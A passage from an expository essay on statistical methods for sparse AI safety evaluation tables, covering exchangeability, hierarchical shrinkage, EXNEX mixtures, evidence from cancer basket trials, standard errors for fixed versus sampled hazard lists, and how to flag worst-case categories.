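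Exchangeable categories can have very different failure rates. In 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to an exchangeable prior for schools because records showed that schools differ widely (quoted in *understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a thanksgiving themed post*, 2022). But an analyst can know that schools differ without knowing which are better. An analyst who expects three of 20 hazards to have high failure rates, but doesn't know which three, can still treat all 20 as exchangeable. In *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, Thall, Wathen and colleagues likewise let a drug's effect differ between disease subtypes while assuming beforehand that the effects are exchangeable.

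Kempthorne made a better point in the rest of his remark, that students from different backgrounds perform differently on tests. If analysts know the backgrounds of each school's students, swapping two schools' labels does change what they should expect.

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement to a statistical model. As *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) states it, an infinite sequence of pass-fail results is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of sequences whose results are independent with a common rate. The analyst can proceed as if someone had drawn a failure rate $p$ from a distribution $F$, and every response then failed independently with that probability. A particular sequence with $y$ failures in $n$ responses has probability

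$$\int_0^1 p^y(1-p)^{n-y}\,dF(p).$$

Real evaluations are finite, so the exact theorem can fail. Suppose an analyst knows that exactly one of two responses will be a failure, but not which. The two are exchangeable, but no mixture describes them. Under any mixture, both fail with probability $\mathrm{E}(p^2)$, which is zero only if $p$ is always zero, and then neither could fail.

The theorem still holds approximately for a small part of a long sequence. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives a bound that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980. If $k$ pass-fail results belong to an exchangeable sequence of length $N$, some mixture matches their distribution to within $4k/N$. For five prompts from a supply of 1,000, the bound is 0.02.

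The 20 categories may be the whole list of hazards, in which case we can't treat them as part of a longer sequence. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, point out that independent draws from a common distribution are a stronger assumption than finite exchangeability. For example, such a model can't make the rates negatively correlated, but they might be if a developer had a fixed budget for safety training and extra work on one hazard left less for the others. However, among 20 exchangeable categories, the correlation between any two rates can't be below $-1/19$, or about −0.05. The finite list is therefore a minor concern compared with whether the categories are exchangeable at all.

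### Responses within a category, and the categories themselves

The beta-binomial model uses exchangeability twice. First, it assumes that responses within a category are exchangeable, so their order doesn't matter and the count contains all the relevant information. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability, because the analyst may reorder responses within a category but not move them between categories. *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (2009) studies when such finite sequences can be extended to longer ones. If they can be extended indefinitely, each category has its own failure rate, and its count is binomial given that rate.

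We need a further assumption to link one category's rate to another's, and here we assume that the categories are exchangeable too. By de Finetti's argument, we can then treat the rates as draws from a common distribution. We still have to choose the shape of that distribution, which could be beta, logistic-normal or something else.

An analyst who reports each category separately needs only the assumption about responses. That assumption fails if, say, three prompts in every category are in English and two are in Swahili, and the analyst has reason to expect more failures in Swahili. A count of two failures then doesn't show whether both came from the Swahili prompts. Recording the language of each prompt would fix this without changing the assumption about categories.

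Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as going from a sample to a new individual. They justify it by exchangeability, or by R. A. Fisher's idea of a subpopulation to which the sample and the individual both belong. A safety evaluator who shrinks the estimate for election prompts towards the other 19 categories makes a similar inference and needs a reason to believe those 19 are the right comparison.

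### How the assumption fails in safety testing

Developers put more safety training into some hazards than others. If an evaluator knows that a developer did a lot of safety training on biological weapons and hardly any on medical advice, those two labels aren't interchangeable. An outside evaluator may not know this, so the same categories can be exchangeable for the outsider but not for the developer. A developer who treats them as exchangeable in a published report is ignoring information that readers would want.

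Results from earlier models are another source of such knowledge. In the refusal study by Li and colleagues, specialized advice was GPT-4o's worst small category. Anyone who saw that result before testing GPT-5.3 had reason to expect a high failure rate there, and it was GPT-5.3's worst small category too. But GPT-5.3 had no failures on elections, GPT-4o's second-worst. Across the seven small categories, the two models' failure rates have a correlation of 0.56, which drops to −0.79 without specialized advice. Neither number is reliable with so few categories, but it would be reasonable to treat specialized advice as different and pool the other six.

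Some categories involve a different kind of test. The model can fail in different ways when it can run code or send emails than when it only writes text. Language creates a similar problem, especially if the table crosses it with hazard. If the 20 categories were ten hazards in two languages, "privacy in English" would share a hazard with "privacy in Swahili" and a language with every other English category, so swapping its label with an arbitrary one would change which categories it is related to.

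Overlapping categories are also more closely related to each other than to the rest. A request to track someone's phone could belong under privacy or non-violent crime. Overlap is especially likely when evaluators combine benchmarks. The two benchmarks in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, for example, have separately written category lists, so a single table of all 58 categories would probably include some hazards twice.

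Overlap between categories makes the overall rate look more precise than it is. In an extreme case, the 20 categories in the invented table would be ten pairs, with both members of a pair having the same failure rate. The table would then effectively have ten categories with ten responses each. With $\rho = 0.40$, the standard error of the overall rate would be 7.9 percentage points instead of 5.9.

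Testers may also add a category because they have already seen the model fail there. Suppose they try one prompt from each of many candidate hazards and keep only those that fail. A failure makes a high rate more likely, so the average rate among the hazards they keep is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}(p^2)}{\mathrm{E}(p)} = \mu + \rho(1-\mu).$$

With $\mu = 0.16$ and $\rho = 0.40$, this is 50%. Suppose that one of these hazards passes all five prompts in the main evaluation. Treating it like any other category gives an estimated failure rate of 4%, but counting the earlier failure as a sixth response gives 17%. Evaluators can make this correction only if they record how each category entered the list.

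### One category known to be different

In the invented table, suppose the evaluator knew before testing that the category with five failures was unlike the rest, perhaps because the developer had left that hazard out of safety training. The other 19 categories have 11 failures in 95 responses, or 11.6%. Their moment estimate of $\rho$ is 0.15, as in the jackknife, compared with 0.40 for all 20 categories. Most of the apparent spread came from the one category that the evaluator already expected to differ.

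The lower $\rho$ increases shrinkage for every other category by reducing the weight on its own results from 0.77 to 0.46. The estimate falls from 50% to 34% for a category with three failures and rises from 3.7% to 6.2% for a category with none. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, the estimates for the 12 categories with no failures move from below the limit to above it.

Including the different category therefore weakens pooling for the other 19. Shrinkage reduces the typical error by only 1.6 percentage points when that category is in the model, compared with 4.2 points (from 13.2 to 9.0) for the remaining categories when it is left out. Neither figure accounts for uncertainty in the fitted values.

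The estimate for the category with five failures no longer uses data from the rest, so its interval is the Clopper-Pearson one, from 0.48 to 1. That seems right if the evaluator has no reason to compare that category with the others.

The justification depends on when the evaluator formed this view. Removing a category because it had the worst result uses the same arithmetic, but it would understate the spread if the category was an extreme member of the same population. It is safest to record any exceptions, with reasons, before running the test.

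### Models that relax the assumption

Covariates are the most direct remedy when the analyst knows why categories differ. In the logistic-normal model, a feature $x_i$, such as whether the category involves tool use, enters the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \eta + b\,x_i + \tau z_i.$$

The categories then need to be exchangeable only given $x_i$. Modeling one category separately amounts to giving it its own covariate.

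Medical trials often use an established response rate as the adjustment. According to Zhou and Ji, *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (Berry, Broglio and colleagues, 2013) pools each disease's change in log-odds from its reference rate, instead of the response rate itself. Someone evaluating an AI model could use a previous model's failure rate in each category as the reference. But rates estimated from ten prompts per category would be very noisy, and a category where the previous model never failed would have reference log-odds of minus infinity.

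An evaluator can also divide the categories into groups, such as text-only categories and those with tools, and assume exchangeability only within each group. Zhou and Ji call this partial exchangeability too, although de Finetti's term in the binary case refers to responses. Each group then has fewer categories from which to estimate its own mean and spread. With five responses per category and a true $\rho$ of 0.3, splitting 20 categories into two groups of ten raises the standard error of each $\hat\rho$ from 0.11 to 0.16. Giving the groups separate means but a common spread avoids most of this loss. *Borrowing Strength with Nonexchangeable Priors over Subpopulations* (2012) instead treats the division into groups as unknown and puts a prior on it. Its method was designed for disease subtypes that are known beforehand not to be exchangeable.

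If the analyst suspects that a few categories don't belong but can't name them, a mixture can let a category opt out. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, call their version EXNEX, for exchangeability–nonexchangeability. With probability $\pi$, a category's rate comes from the shared distribution. Otherwise it comes from a separate prior, and the category borrows nothing. If $f(y)$ and $g(y)$ are the probabilities of $y$ failures in these two cases, the chance that the category has opted out is

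$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,g(y)}{\pi f(y) + (1-\pi)\,g(y)}.$$

For a rough illustration, take the beta distribution fitted to the 19 categories as the shared one, and a uniform prior for any category that opts out. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 5 has probability 1/6. Under the shared distribution, five failures have a probability of only 0.002. With $\pi = 0.5$, the category with five failures opts out with probability 99%, and a category with no failures does so with probability 21%. The resulting estimates are:

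| Failures out of 5 | All 20 in one population | Worst category set apart | Mixture, $\pi$ = 0.9 | Mixture, $\pi$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 19% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| 2 | 34% | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 50% | 34% | 42% | 53% |
| 5 | 81% | Own data only | 83% | 85% |

The mixture handles the worst category well with either value of $\pi$. The estimate for the category with three failures depends more on $\pi$, because that category could belong to the shared population and have a high count by chance, or it could be another outsider. At $\pi = 0.5$ the estimates for clean categories also rise, because the uniform prior for outsiders has a mean failure rate of one half. This prior needs to be chosen as carefully as the prior on the spread.

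A mixture like this, with the same $\pi$ for every category, still treats the categories as exchangeable. It changes the shape of their common distribution, so a few unusual rates are less surprising. Zhou and Ji make the same point about mixtures with several clusters, and also mention heavy-tailed distributions, which shrink extreme groups less. To express knowledge about a particular hazard, the analyst has to give that hazard its own $\pi$ or its own prior.

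In *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, Wojciekowski (2026) reruns EXNEX on a trial of the drug imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer. The subtypes had between two and 29 patients, and 28 of the 179 patients responded. The estimated response rate was 5% for a subtype with no responses among 13 patients and 13% (interval almost 0 to 43%) for one with no responses among two patients. In simulated trials with true rates of 10% in three groups and 50% in a fourth, the average estimate was 47% for the fourth group and one or two percentage points too high for the others.

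### Evidence from cancer basket trials

The sarcoma study is a basket trial, which tests one drug on several types of cancer, usually because they share a genetic change. Each type is a basket, and each patient either responds or doesn't. A response corresponds to a pass in a safety evaluation. The most serious mistake is concluding that a drug works in a basket where it doesn't, because it works in the others. In safety testing, the equivalent is clearing a dangerous category because the model behaves well in the others.

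Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, simulated trials with four cancer types and up to 30 patients in each. An ineffective drug had a response rate of 20%. They tuned every method to give 10% false positives per group when the drug worked nowhere, and ran 5,000 simulated trials for each scenario. The chances of declaring the drug effective included:

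| Method | All four groups respond at 35% (correct) | One group at 20%, the others at 45% (false positive for that group) | One group at 35%, the others at 20% (correct for that group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 72% | 10% | 72% |
| Hierarchical model, inverse-gamma prior | 97% | 55% | 57% |
| Hierarchical model, half-normal prior | 95% | 49% | 65% |
| Calibrated hierarchical model | 81% | 12% | 69% |

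Sharing information across groups helps a lot when all groups respond. But when three groups were effective and one was not, the ordinary hierarchical models wrongly declared the ineffective group effective about half the time. The calibrated version sets the spread between groups using a preset function of how different they look, instead of estimating it. This prevents most of the false positives but gives up much of the benefit of sharing.

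Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, had already concluded from simulations that outcome data contain too little information to determine whether borrowing is appropriate. Chu and Yuan support this, describing the posterior distributions of the spread as essentially identical whether all four groups respond or only two do. But their averages suggest a real difference, since the estimated variance between groups at the end of the trial was 0.07 when all four responded and 1.01 when two did. The data contained some information about the spread, but the false-positive rate for the two ineffective groups was still about 40%.

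The decision threshold is probably part of the problem. In a similar simulation with four baskets of 20 patients, Zhou and Ji compared the posterior probability each method should require before declaring a drug effective. Moderate borrowing needed a threshold of 0.946 to limit the chance of any false positive to 5% when the drug works in no basket. It needed 0.996 to keep that limit in all six of their scenarios, including those with a mix of effective and ineffective baskets. At that stricter threshold, borrowing still helped when the drug worked in every basket, but usually had less power than separate analysis in the mixed scenarios. A safety evaluator should therefore set the threshold using simulated tables with one bad category among good ones, even if that removes some of the advantage of borrowing.

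Basket-trial papers often use "exchangeable" to mean "similar", which makes the evidence harder to interpret. For example, *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) says that exchangeability is often violated because a drug works in only some cancers. By de Finetti's definition, that violates exchangeability only if someone knew beforehand which cancers those would be. If no one knew, the simulations show what happens when exchangeable groups differ a lot, there are too few groups to estimate the spread well, and the assumed distribution may have the wrong shape.

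Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients. In one set of simulations, they fixed which baskets the treatment worked in. When it worked in two to four baskets, the hierarchical model's false-positive rate for the ineffective baskets ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%, against a target of 10%. The rate for EXNEX reached 16.1% when the treatment worked in four of the five.

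In another set, they drew each basket's true response rate at random, from either an ineffective range (0 to 15%) or an effective one (35% to 50%). All baskets followed the same rule, so they were exchangeable by construction. The results over 20,000 simulated trials were:

| Method | False-positive rate | Power | Correct about all five baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
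| Hierarchical model | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

Both borrowing methods were right about the whole trial more often than separate analysis was, but they also produced more false positives. A false positive in early cancer research can lead to an expensive larger trial that fails, but in a safety evaluation it could lead to the release of a dangerous model, so the better overall record is less persuasive there. EXNEX looks like the best compromise of the three.

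Chu and Yuan's results probably overstate the danger for a table with 20 categories, because they estimated the spread from only four groups. But their groups had up to 30 patients each, compared with five responses per category here, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more.

### Why the counts can rarely settle the question

The invented table gives the number of categories with each count, without naming them. Reordering the labels produces the same table, so it contains no evidence about exchangeability. The outlying category doesn't help either. If all 20 categories come from one beta distribution with a mean of 0.16 and a $\rho$ of 0.40, at least one will fail five times out of five in 44% of tables. Under the distribution fitted to the other 19, this would happen in only 4%. The result could have come from a single widely spread population or from a narrower one with one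 outsider.

If the analyst knows the categories' names, they can compare groups chosen in advance. Suppose five of the 20 categories involve tools and 15 don't. Given the spread in the invented table, the difference between the two groups' average failure rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The observed difference would have to reach 29 points to be statistically significant, and the true difference would have to be about 40 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Unlimited responses per category would lower the significance threshold only to about 25 points, because there would still be only five categories with tools. A non-significant result is therefore very weak support for treating the two kinds of category as exchangeable.

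Mixture models have the same limitation. Daniells and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib with five baskets of between seven and 20 patients. The response rate was 40% in lung cancer and 0% in colorectal cancer. A chi-squared test of equal rates on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.16. With EXNEX, each basket started with a 50% probability of being exchangeable, and the data only moved these probabilities to between 36% and 50%. The colorectal basket, which had ten patients, kept the highest probability. In the calculation for the invented table, the category with five failures had a probability near 100% of not being exchangeable because the shared distribution was treated as known. When the model also has to estimate that distribution from five baskets, the distribution can widen to include an extreme basket.

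The choice of model affects the colorectal result. With separate analysis, the estimated response rate was 1%, and the probability that the true rate exceeded 15%, the rate used to define inactivity, was under 1%. These figures rose to 6% and 11% with EXNEX, and to 10% and 26% with the hierarchical model. The trial's design offered better evidence than the counts about whether colorectal cancer was exchangeable with the other cancers. Zhou and Ji note that the trial included another colorectal cohort, which received vemurafenib with a second drug, cetuximab. This suggests that the investigators already had reasons to think colorectal cancer might need different treatment.

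For a different drug, larotrectinib, biological knowledge supported complete pooling. The drug targets the product of a gene fusion that drives the cancer regardless of the tissue where it grows. Its trial had only 55 patients across 12 cancer types, and the statistical analysis ignored cancer type. The overall response rate was 75%, with an interval from 61% to 85%, and regulators approved the drug across cancer types. Freidlin and Korn also think simple pooling may be useful when there is a strong scientific reason to expect a drug to be equally active across cancer types.

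Safety evaluators rarely understand why a model refuses a request as well as oncologists understand that gene fusion, but they can still ask what the categories share. If one general-purpose filter handles every hazard, failures in different categories have a common cause, and sharing evidence is easier to defend. If the developer built a separate filter for each hazard, good results on 19 of them are much weaker evidence about the twentieth. Evaluators can also ask people who know the system but haven't seen the results to predict which of two categories will fail more often. If those people can give a reason, the statistical model should account for it by adding a covariate, putting the categories in separate groups, or setting one apart.

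## Which failure rate the result should describe

Some disputes about analysing a sparse table are really about which failure rate the analyst wants: the average over these categories, the average over a wider population of categories, the rate in one category, or the rate in the worst one. An average over the 20 listed hazards needs no assumption about how the hazards relate to each other, but a claim about untested hazards depends heavily on such an assumption.

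### Two standard errors for one average

In the invented table, the estimated failure rate is 16% both for the average over these 20 categories and for the average over a population they came from. The standard error is 0.029 for the first average and 0.059 for the second, compared with the binomial value of 0.037.

All three come from splitting the variance of a single response into two parts. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the category rates and $v$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over categories, then

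$$\mu(1-\mu) = v + \sigma^2.$$

The analysis of variance gave $v = 0.085$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.053$, for a total of 0.138.

Suppose someone repeats the evaluation with the same 20 categories and five new prompts in each. The category rates $p_i$ stay where they are, so only the variation inside categories can move the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n} = \frac{v}{mn} = \frac{0.085}{100}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = 0.029.$$

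If the repeat also uses 20 new categories, their rates vary too. The average of $m$ independent category proportions then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{population}} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right) = \frac{v + n\sigma^2}{mn} = \frac{0.349}{100}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = 0.059.$$

The binomial formula has $v + \sigma^2$ in the numerator, which gives 0.037. The coefficient of $\sigma^2$ in the numerator is therefore 0 for the fixed list, 1 in the binomial formula and 5 for the population. For a given overall rate, $v + \sigma^2$ is constant, so more overdispersion means a larger $\sigma^2$ and a smaller $v$. This lowers the standard error for the fixed list and raises it for the population. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which half the items always succeed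 and half always fail. The score is then one half on every repeat, but the binomial formula still gives it a nonzero sampling error.

The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 22% for the fixed list and from 4% to 28% for the population. Using the narrower interval for the population is a mistake because it understates the uncertainty, while using the wider one for the fixed list is merely cautious.

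The binomial standard error is right for the fixed list if the evaluator draws each of the 100 prompts from a random category, because the mix of categories then changes between repeats. Taking exactly five prompts from each category removes that variation.

There are also cases between a fixed list and an unlimited population. If the evaluator picks $m$ categories at random from a list of $M$, the between-category term shrinks by the factor $1 - m/M$, a standard result from survey sampling:

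$$\mathrm{Var} = \left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mn}.$$

| Length of the full list | 20 | 25 | 40 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.059 |

The binomial value reappears at a list of 25, but only by coincidence.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that this factor matters in practice. Qiu predicts how much a benchmark score varies when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources, and checks the predictions against held-out results. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, only ten of which have at least five tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly smaller spread in scores than choosing 40 tasks at random (a ratio of 0.96), because the sample included most of the ten eligible repositories.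 The formula with the factor predicted 0.96, while the textbook formula for clusters predicted 1.07. Qiu also grouped the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When every repeat kept the same mix of groups, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score 99% of the time.

The two targets can require intervals of very different widths. In the coding benchmark that Zhou and colleagues ran five times per problem, the binomial interval from all the runs was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. The formulas above give almost exactly these ratios for the study's median correlation of 0.744.

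The choice of target also affects comparisons between models. In the refusal study, GPT-4o's rate was 7 points higher than GPT-5.3's, with a standard error of 9.5 points for a wider population of categories. For the seven small categories alone, the standard error is about 5.7 points (treating the two models' responses as independent), and the interval is −4 to 18 points instead of −16 to 30. Neither interval shows which model is safer. More prompts per category could settle the comparison for these seven categories but still leave it unresolved for the wider population.

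### The NIST distinction

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focuses on the choice between two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

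NIST's *New Report*, an official summary, describes a comparison of three ways to calculate an interval. The simplest averages the questions' scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. According to the report, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. A method that uses repeated runs of each question, without a regression model, gives a valid and much narrower interval for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

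The third method is a generalized linear mixed model, the same family as the logistic-normal model. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar point estimates, and this one had the narrowest intervals. That precision depends on additional assumptions about the questions, and the fitted model can help check some of them.

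The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging logical arguments. Results on the table task varied less from run to run but more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and runs, the table task should therefore have a smaller standard error than the logic task for benchmark accuracy, but a larger one for generalized accuracy.

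Keller and colleagues distinguish between the questions in the benchmark and other questions like them. A table of hazards adds another level, the category, and the standard error of 0.029 is for a target between their two. The categories are fixed, but the prompts stand for many others that could have been written about the same hazard. If the 100 prompts are also fixed, only the randomness in the model's output remains. The standard error would then usually be smaller than 0.029, but one run per prompt isn't enough to measure it.

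### Whether a hazard list is a sample

A mixed model can include a random effect for each category as easily as one for each question. Including category effects makes the result an average over a population of hazards, whether or not such a population exists.

We can at least describe a population of prompts about a hazard such as election fraud, even if nobody samples from it properly. The hazards themselves are harder to treat as a sample. Their lists come from policies, laws and committees, and people include hazards that seem serious or have caused trouble before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem with their programming questions. They used the most recent ones available, so treating them as a sample from a larger population is an idealisation.

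The direction of the error is also unknown for a hazard list. Developers may train against the same public lists that evaluators use, and models would then fail more often on unlisted hazards than on listed ones. If testers add hazards after seeing failures, the listed hazards would show a higher failure rate than the rest. A standard error of 0.059 accounts for neither possibility, because it measures only the variation from random sampling.

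The population figure, 0.059, is still useful because it gives a rough idea of how much the average could change if another group had drawn up a different but reasonable list. But a claim about "these 20 hazards" should use 0.029, and a claim about safety in general needs an argument that the list is representative.

The average over a population is also a poor predictor of the failure rate for any single untested hazard. Under the beta distribution fitted by moments, the middle 95% of category rates runs from almost 0 to 82%. More data would narrow the interval for the average but wouldn't reduce the variation between hazards.

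### Why shrunken estimates hide the worst category

Shrinkage gives the smallest squared error on average, and a side effect is that the estimates are too close together. For the moment fit, the three standard deviations are:

| Rates across the 20 categories | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Raw proportions | 0.26 |
| True rates, as estimated by the model | 0.23 |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.20 |

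Raw proportions are more spread out than the true rates because they include sampling noise, while shrunken estimates are less spread out because each is the mean of a range of plausible rates and leaves out the width of that range. If $w = n/(n+\kappa)$ is the weight on a category's own data, the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$ for the raw proportions, $\sigma$ for the true rates and $\sigma\sqrt{w}$ for the shrunken estimates.

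The category with five failures stands out so clearly that its shrunken estimate, 81%, is almost the same as the expected value of the highest rate in the whole table, about 82%. The 12 categories with no failures each have an estimate of just under 4%, but a few of them probably passed all five prompts by luck. Under the fitted model, the highest true rate among the 12 has an expected value of about 19%, and there is a 78% chance that at least one of them fails more than 10% of the time. A reader who sees 12 estimates of 4% could easily conclude that none of these hazards is a problem.

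Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, argue that the best estimate depends on its purpose. The goal might be accurate individual rates, an accurate histogram of the rates, or accurate ranks, and no one set of estimates is best for all three. They propose a compromise that first estimates the histogram and the ranks, and it did well on all three goals in their analysis.

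Constrained Bayes, a simpler correction that dates to work by Thomas Louis in 1984, moves the shrunken estimates away from their mean until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true rates. In the invented table, this multiplies each distance from 16% by about 1.14, so a clean category goes from 4% to 2% and the category with five failures goes from 81% to 90%. A typical error rises only from 11.1 to 11.5 percentage points. But the clean categories now look even safer, so correcting the histogram doesn't help find a dangerous category among them. Laird and Louis note that these histogram estimates don't explicitly estimate ranks.

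Lockwood's R function *triple_goal* makes these methods easy to apply. It returns the ordinary shrunken, constrained and triple-goal estimates, along with the ranks. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) argue in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that a single set of estimates that does well on every goal makes results easier to communicate and more credible. That is a good reason to use one for a general league table, but in a safety report, a separate number for the worst case seems clearer than a compromise between goals.

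### Ranks and the chance of exceeding a threshold

When every category has the same number of responses, all sensible methods rank the categories in the same order, and the 12 with no failures tie. Methods disagree when the number of responses differs. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, explain that ranking by raw proportions tends to put small groups at the extremes because their results are noisy, while ranking by significance tests tends to put large groups there.

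Their general-purpose alternative is the expected rank. For category $k$, this is the sum, over all categories $j$ (including $k$ itself), of the probability that $p_k \ge p_j$. If the aim is only to find the worst tenth or fifth of categories, ranking them by their probability of being in that group is slightly better.

Even the best estimates of rank can be unreliable. Lin and colleagues simulated 200 groups with normally distributed data. When the noise variance was a third of the true variance between groups, a group ranked at the 80th percentile had only a 42% chance of actually being in the top fifth. The invented table has a similar ratio, 0.30. Lin and colleagues found the same problem in death rates at 3,173 kidney dialysis centres, where some centres ranked in the worst tenth had as low as a 45% chance of truly belonging to the worst fifth. *ICAT* (2026), a test of whether video-generating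 models can predict physical accidents, has 27 cases in its smallest hazard category and warns that such categories can't support a stable ranking.

A rank also can't show whether a category is acceptable, since some category comes last even if all of them are safe. The chance that a category's failure rate exceeds a stated limit is more useful. Normand and colleagues proposed this measure in 1997 for comparing medical providers, and Lin and colleagues show that, with a suitable limit, it is nearly the best way to find a worst group of a given size. For the moment fit, the chances are:

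| Failures out of 5 | Shrunken estimate | Chance above 5% | Chance above 20% | Chance above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 22% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 19% | 85% | 39% | 4% |
| 2 | 34% | 99% | 77% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | over 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 81% | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |

A clean category has an estimated failure rate below 5%, but there is still a 22% chance that its true rate is above 5%. With the maximum likelihood fit, the chance is about 26%. Both figures depend on the assumed beta shape and treat the fitted values as exact.

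The choice of limit can change which category looks worse. Suppose one category has 1 failure in 2 responses and another has 8 in 20. With the same fitted distribution, the chances that their failure rates exceed 20% are 70% and 97%, so the larger category looks worse. With a limit of 50%, the chances are 27% and 14%, and the smaller category looks worse because its failure rate is so uncertain. The analyst should therefore choose the limit before seeing the results.

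### Unequal costs of mistakes

Missing a dangerous category usually costs more than testing a safe one again. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a miss and $C_a$ the cost of a false alarm. If $q$ is the chance that a category exceeds the limit, then clearing it has an expected cost of $qC_m$ and flagging it costs $(1-q)C_a$ on average. Flagging is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}.$$

If the limit is 5% and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator flags any category that is more likely than not to exceed the limit. These are the eight categories with at least one failure. If a miss is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator also flags the 12 categories with no failures, so all 20 need more testing. Few people would put the ratio as low as 3.6 for biological weapons.

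At a ratio of ten, a category would need 15 clean responses to pass under this rule, compared with 59 for an exact 95% limit. The rule requires fewer partly because it allows a 9% chance of being wrong and partly because it uses evidence from the other categories. If those categories aren't comparable to this one, 15 responses are too few.

Grading involves the same trade-off. *Who Judges the Judges?* compared seven automated judges on adversarial prompts, and none had both the highest detection rate for unsafe responses and the lowest false-alarm rate on safe ones. With five responses per category, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of safe responses would report at least one failure in 23% of the categories where every response is safe. One failure is enough to flag a category if false alarms and misses are weighted equally. A sensitive judge is still a reasonable choice if people check the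 failures it reports.

### Weighting by severity or expected use

An evaluator who doesn't want every failure to count equally can choose weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and report $\sum w_i\hat p_i$. For a fixed list, the estimated variance is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{n_i-1}.$$

Several benchmarks already score severity. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 7 (catastrophic, such as death). *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that act in the physical world, averages two language models' ratings from 1 to 10 and sorts hazards into four degrees. The two models' orderings had a correlation of 0.94, and people agreed with the ordering in 93% of 30 test pairs.

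Those checks concern the order of the hazards, but a weighted average also depends on ratios, such as whether a 7 is seven times as bad as a 1. Suppose the category with five failures has a severity of 7 and the other 19 have a severity of 1. The unweighted failure rate is 16%, and using the scores as weights raises it to 35%. If each step on the scale means twice the harm, the weight for a severity of 7 becomes 64 and the rate rises to 80%, even though the order of the hazards is the same.

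Heavy weights also make the average depend on very little data. With a weight of 64, more than three quarters of the result comes from five responses. All five failed, so that category adds zero to the estimated variance, even though its exact interval runs from 48% to 100%. It would be better to test the severe hazards more heavily from the start, or to report them separately.

Weighting each category by its share of use instead estimates how often people will meet a failure in practice. The number of prompts per category is a poor substitute for that share because it usually depends on the test's design. *ICAT*, for example, says that its category sizes reflect the available source material and design choices rather than how often accidents happen.

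*Who Judges the Judges?* shows how much the mix of prompts can affect the overall failure rate. Its four models gave unsafe responses to between 0.93% and 3.35% of plain queries and between 11.68% and 30.05% of adversarial ones. Because 94% of the queries are adversarial, the overall rates run from 11% to 28%. If only 5% of real risky requests were adversarial, none of the four models would have an overall rate above 5%. This reweighted rate is a better forecast for ordinary users, but it would mislead someone worried about determined attackers. Weighting by expected use can also conflict with weighting by severity, since the most dangerous requests are probably among the rarest.

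### What to report for each target

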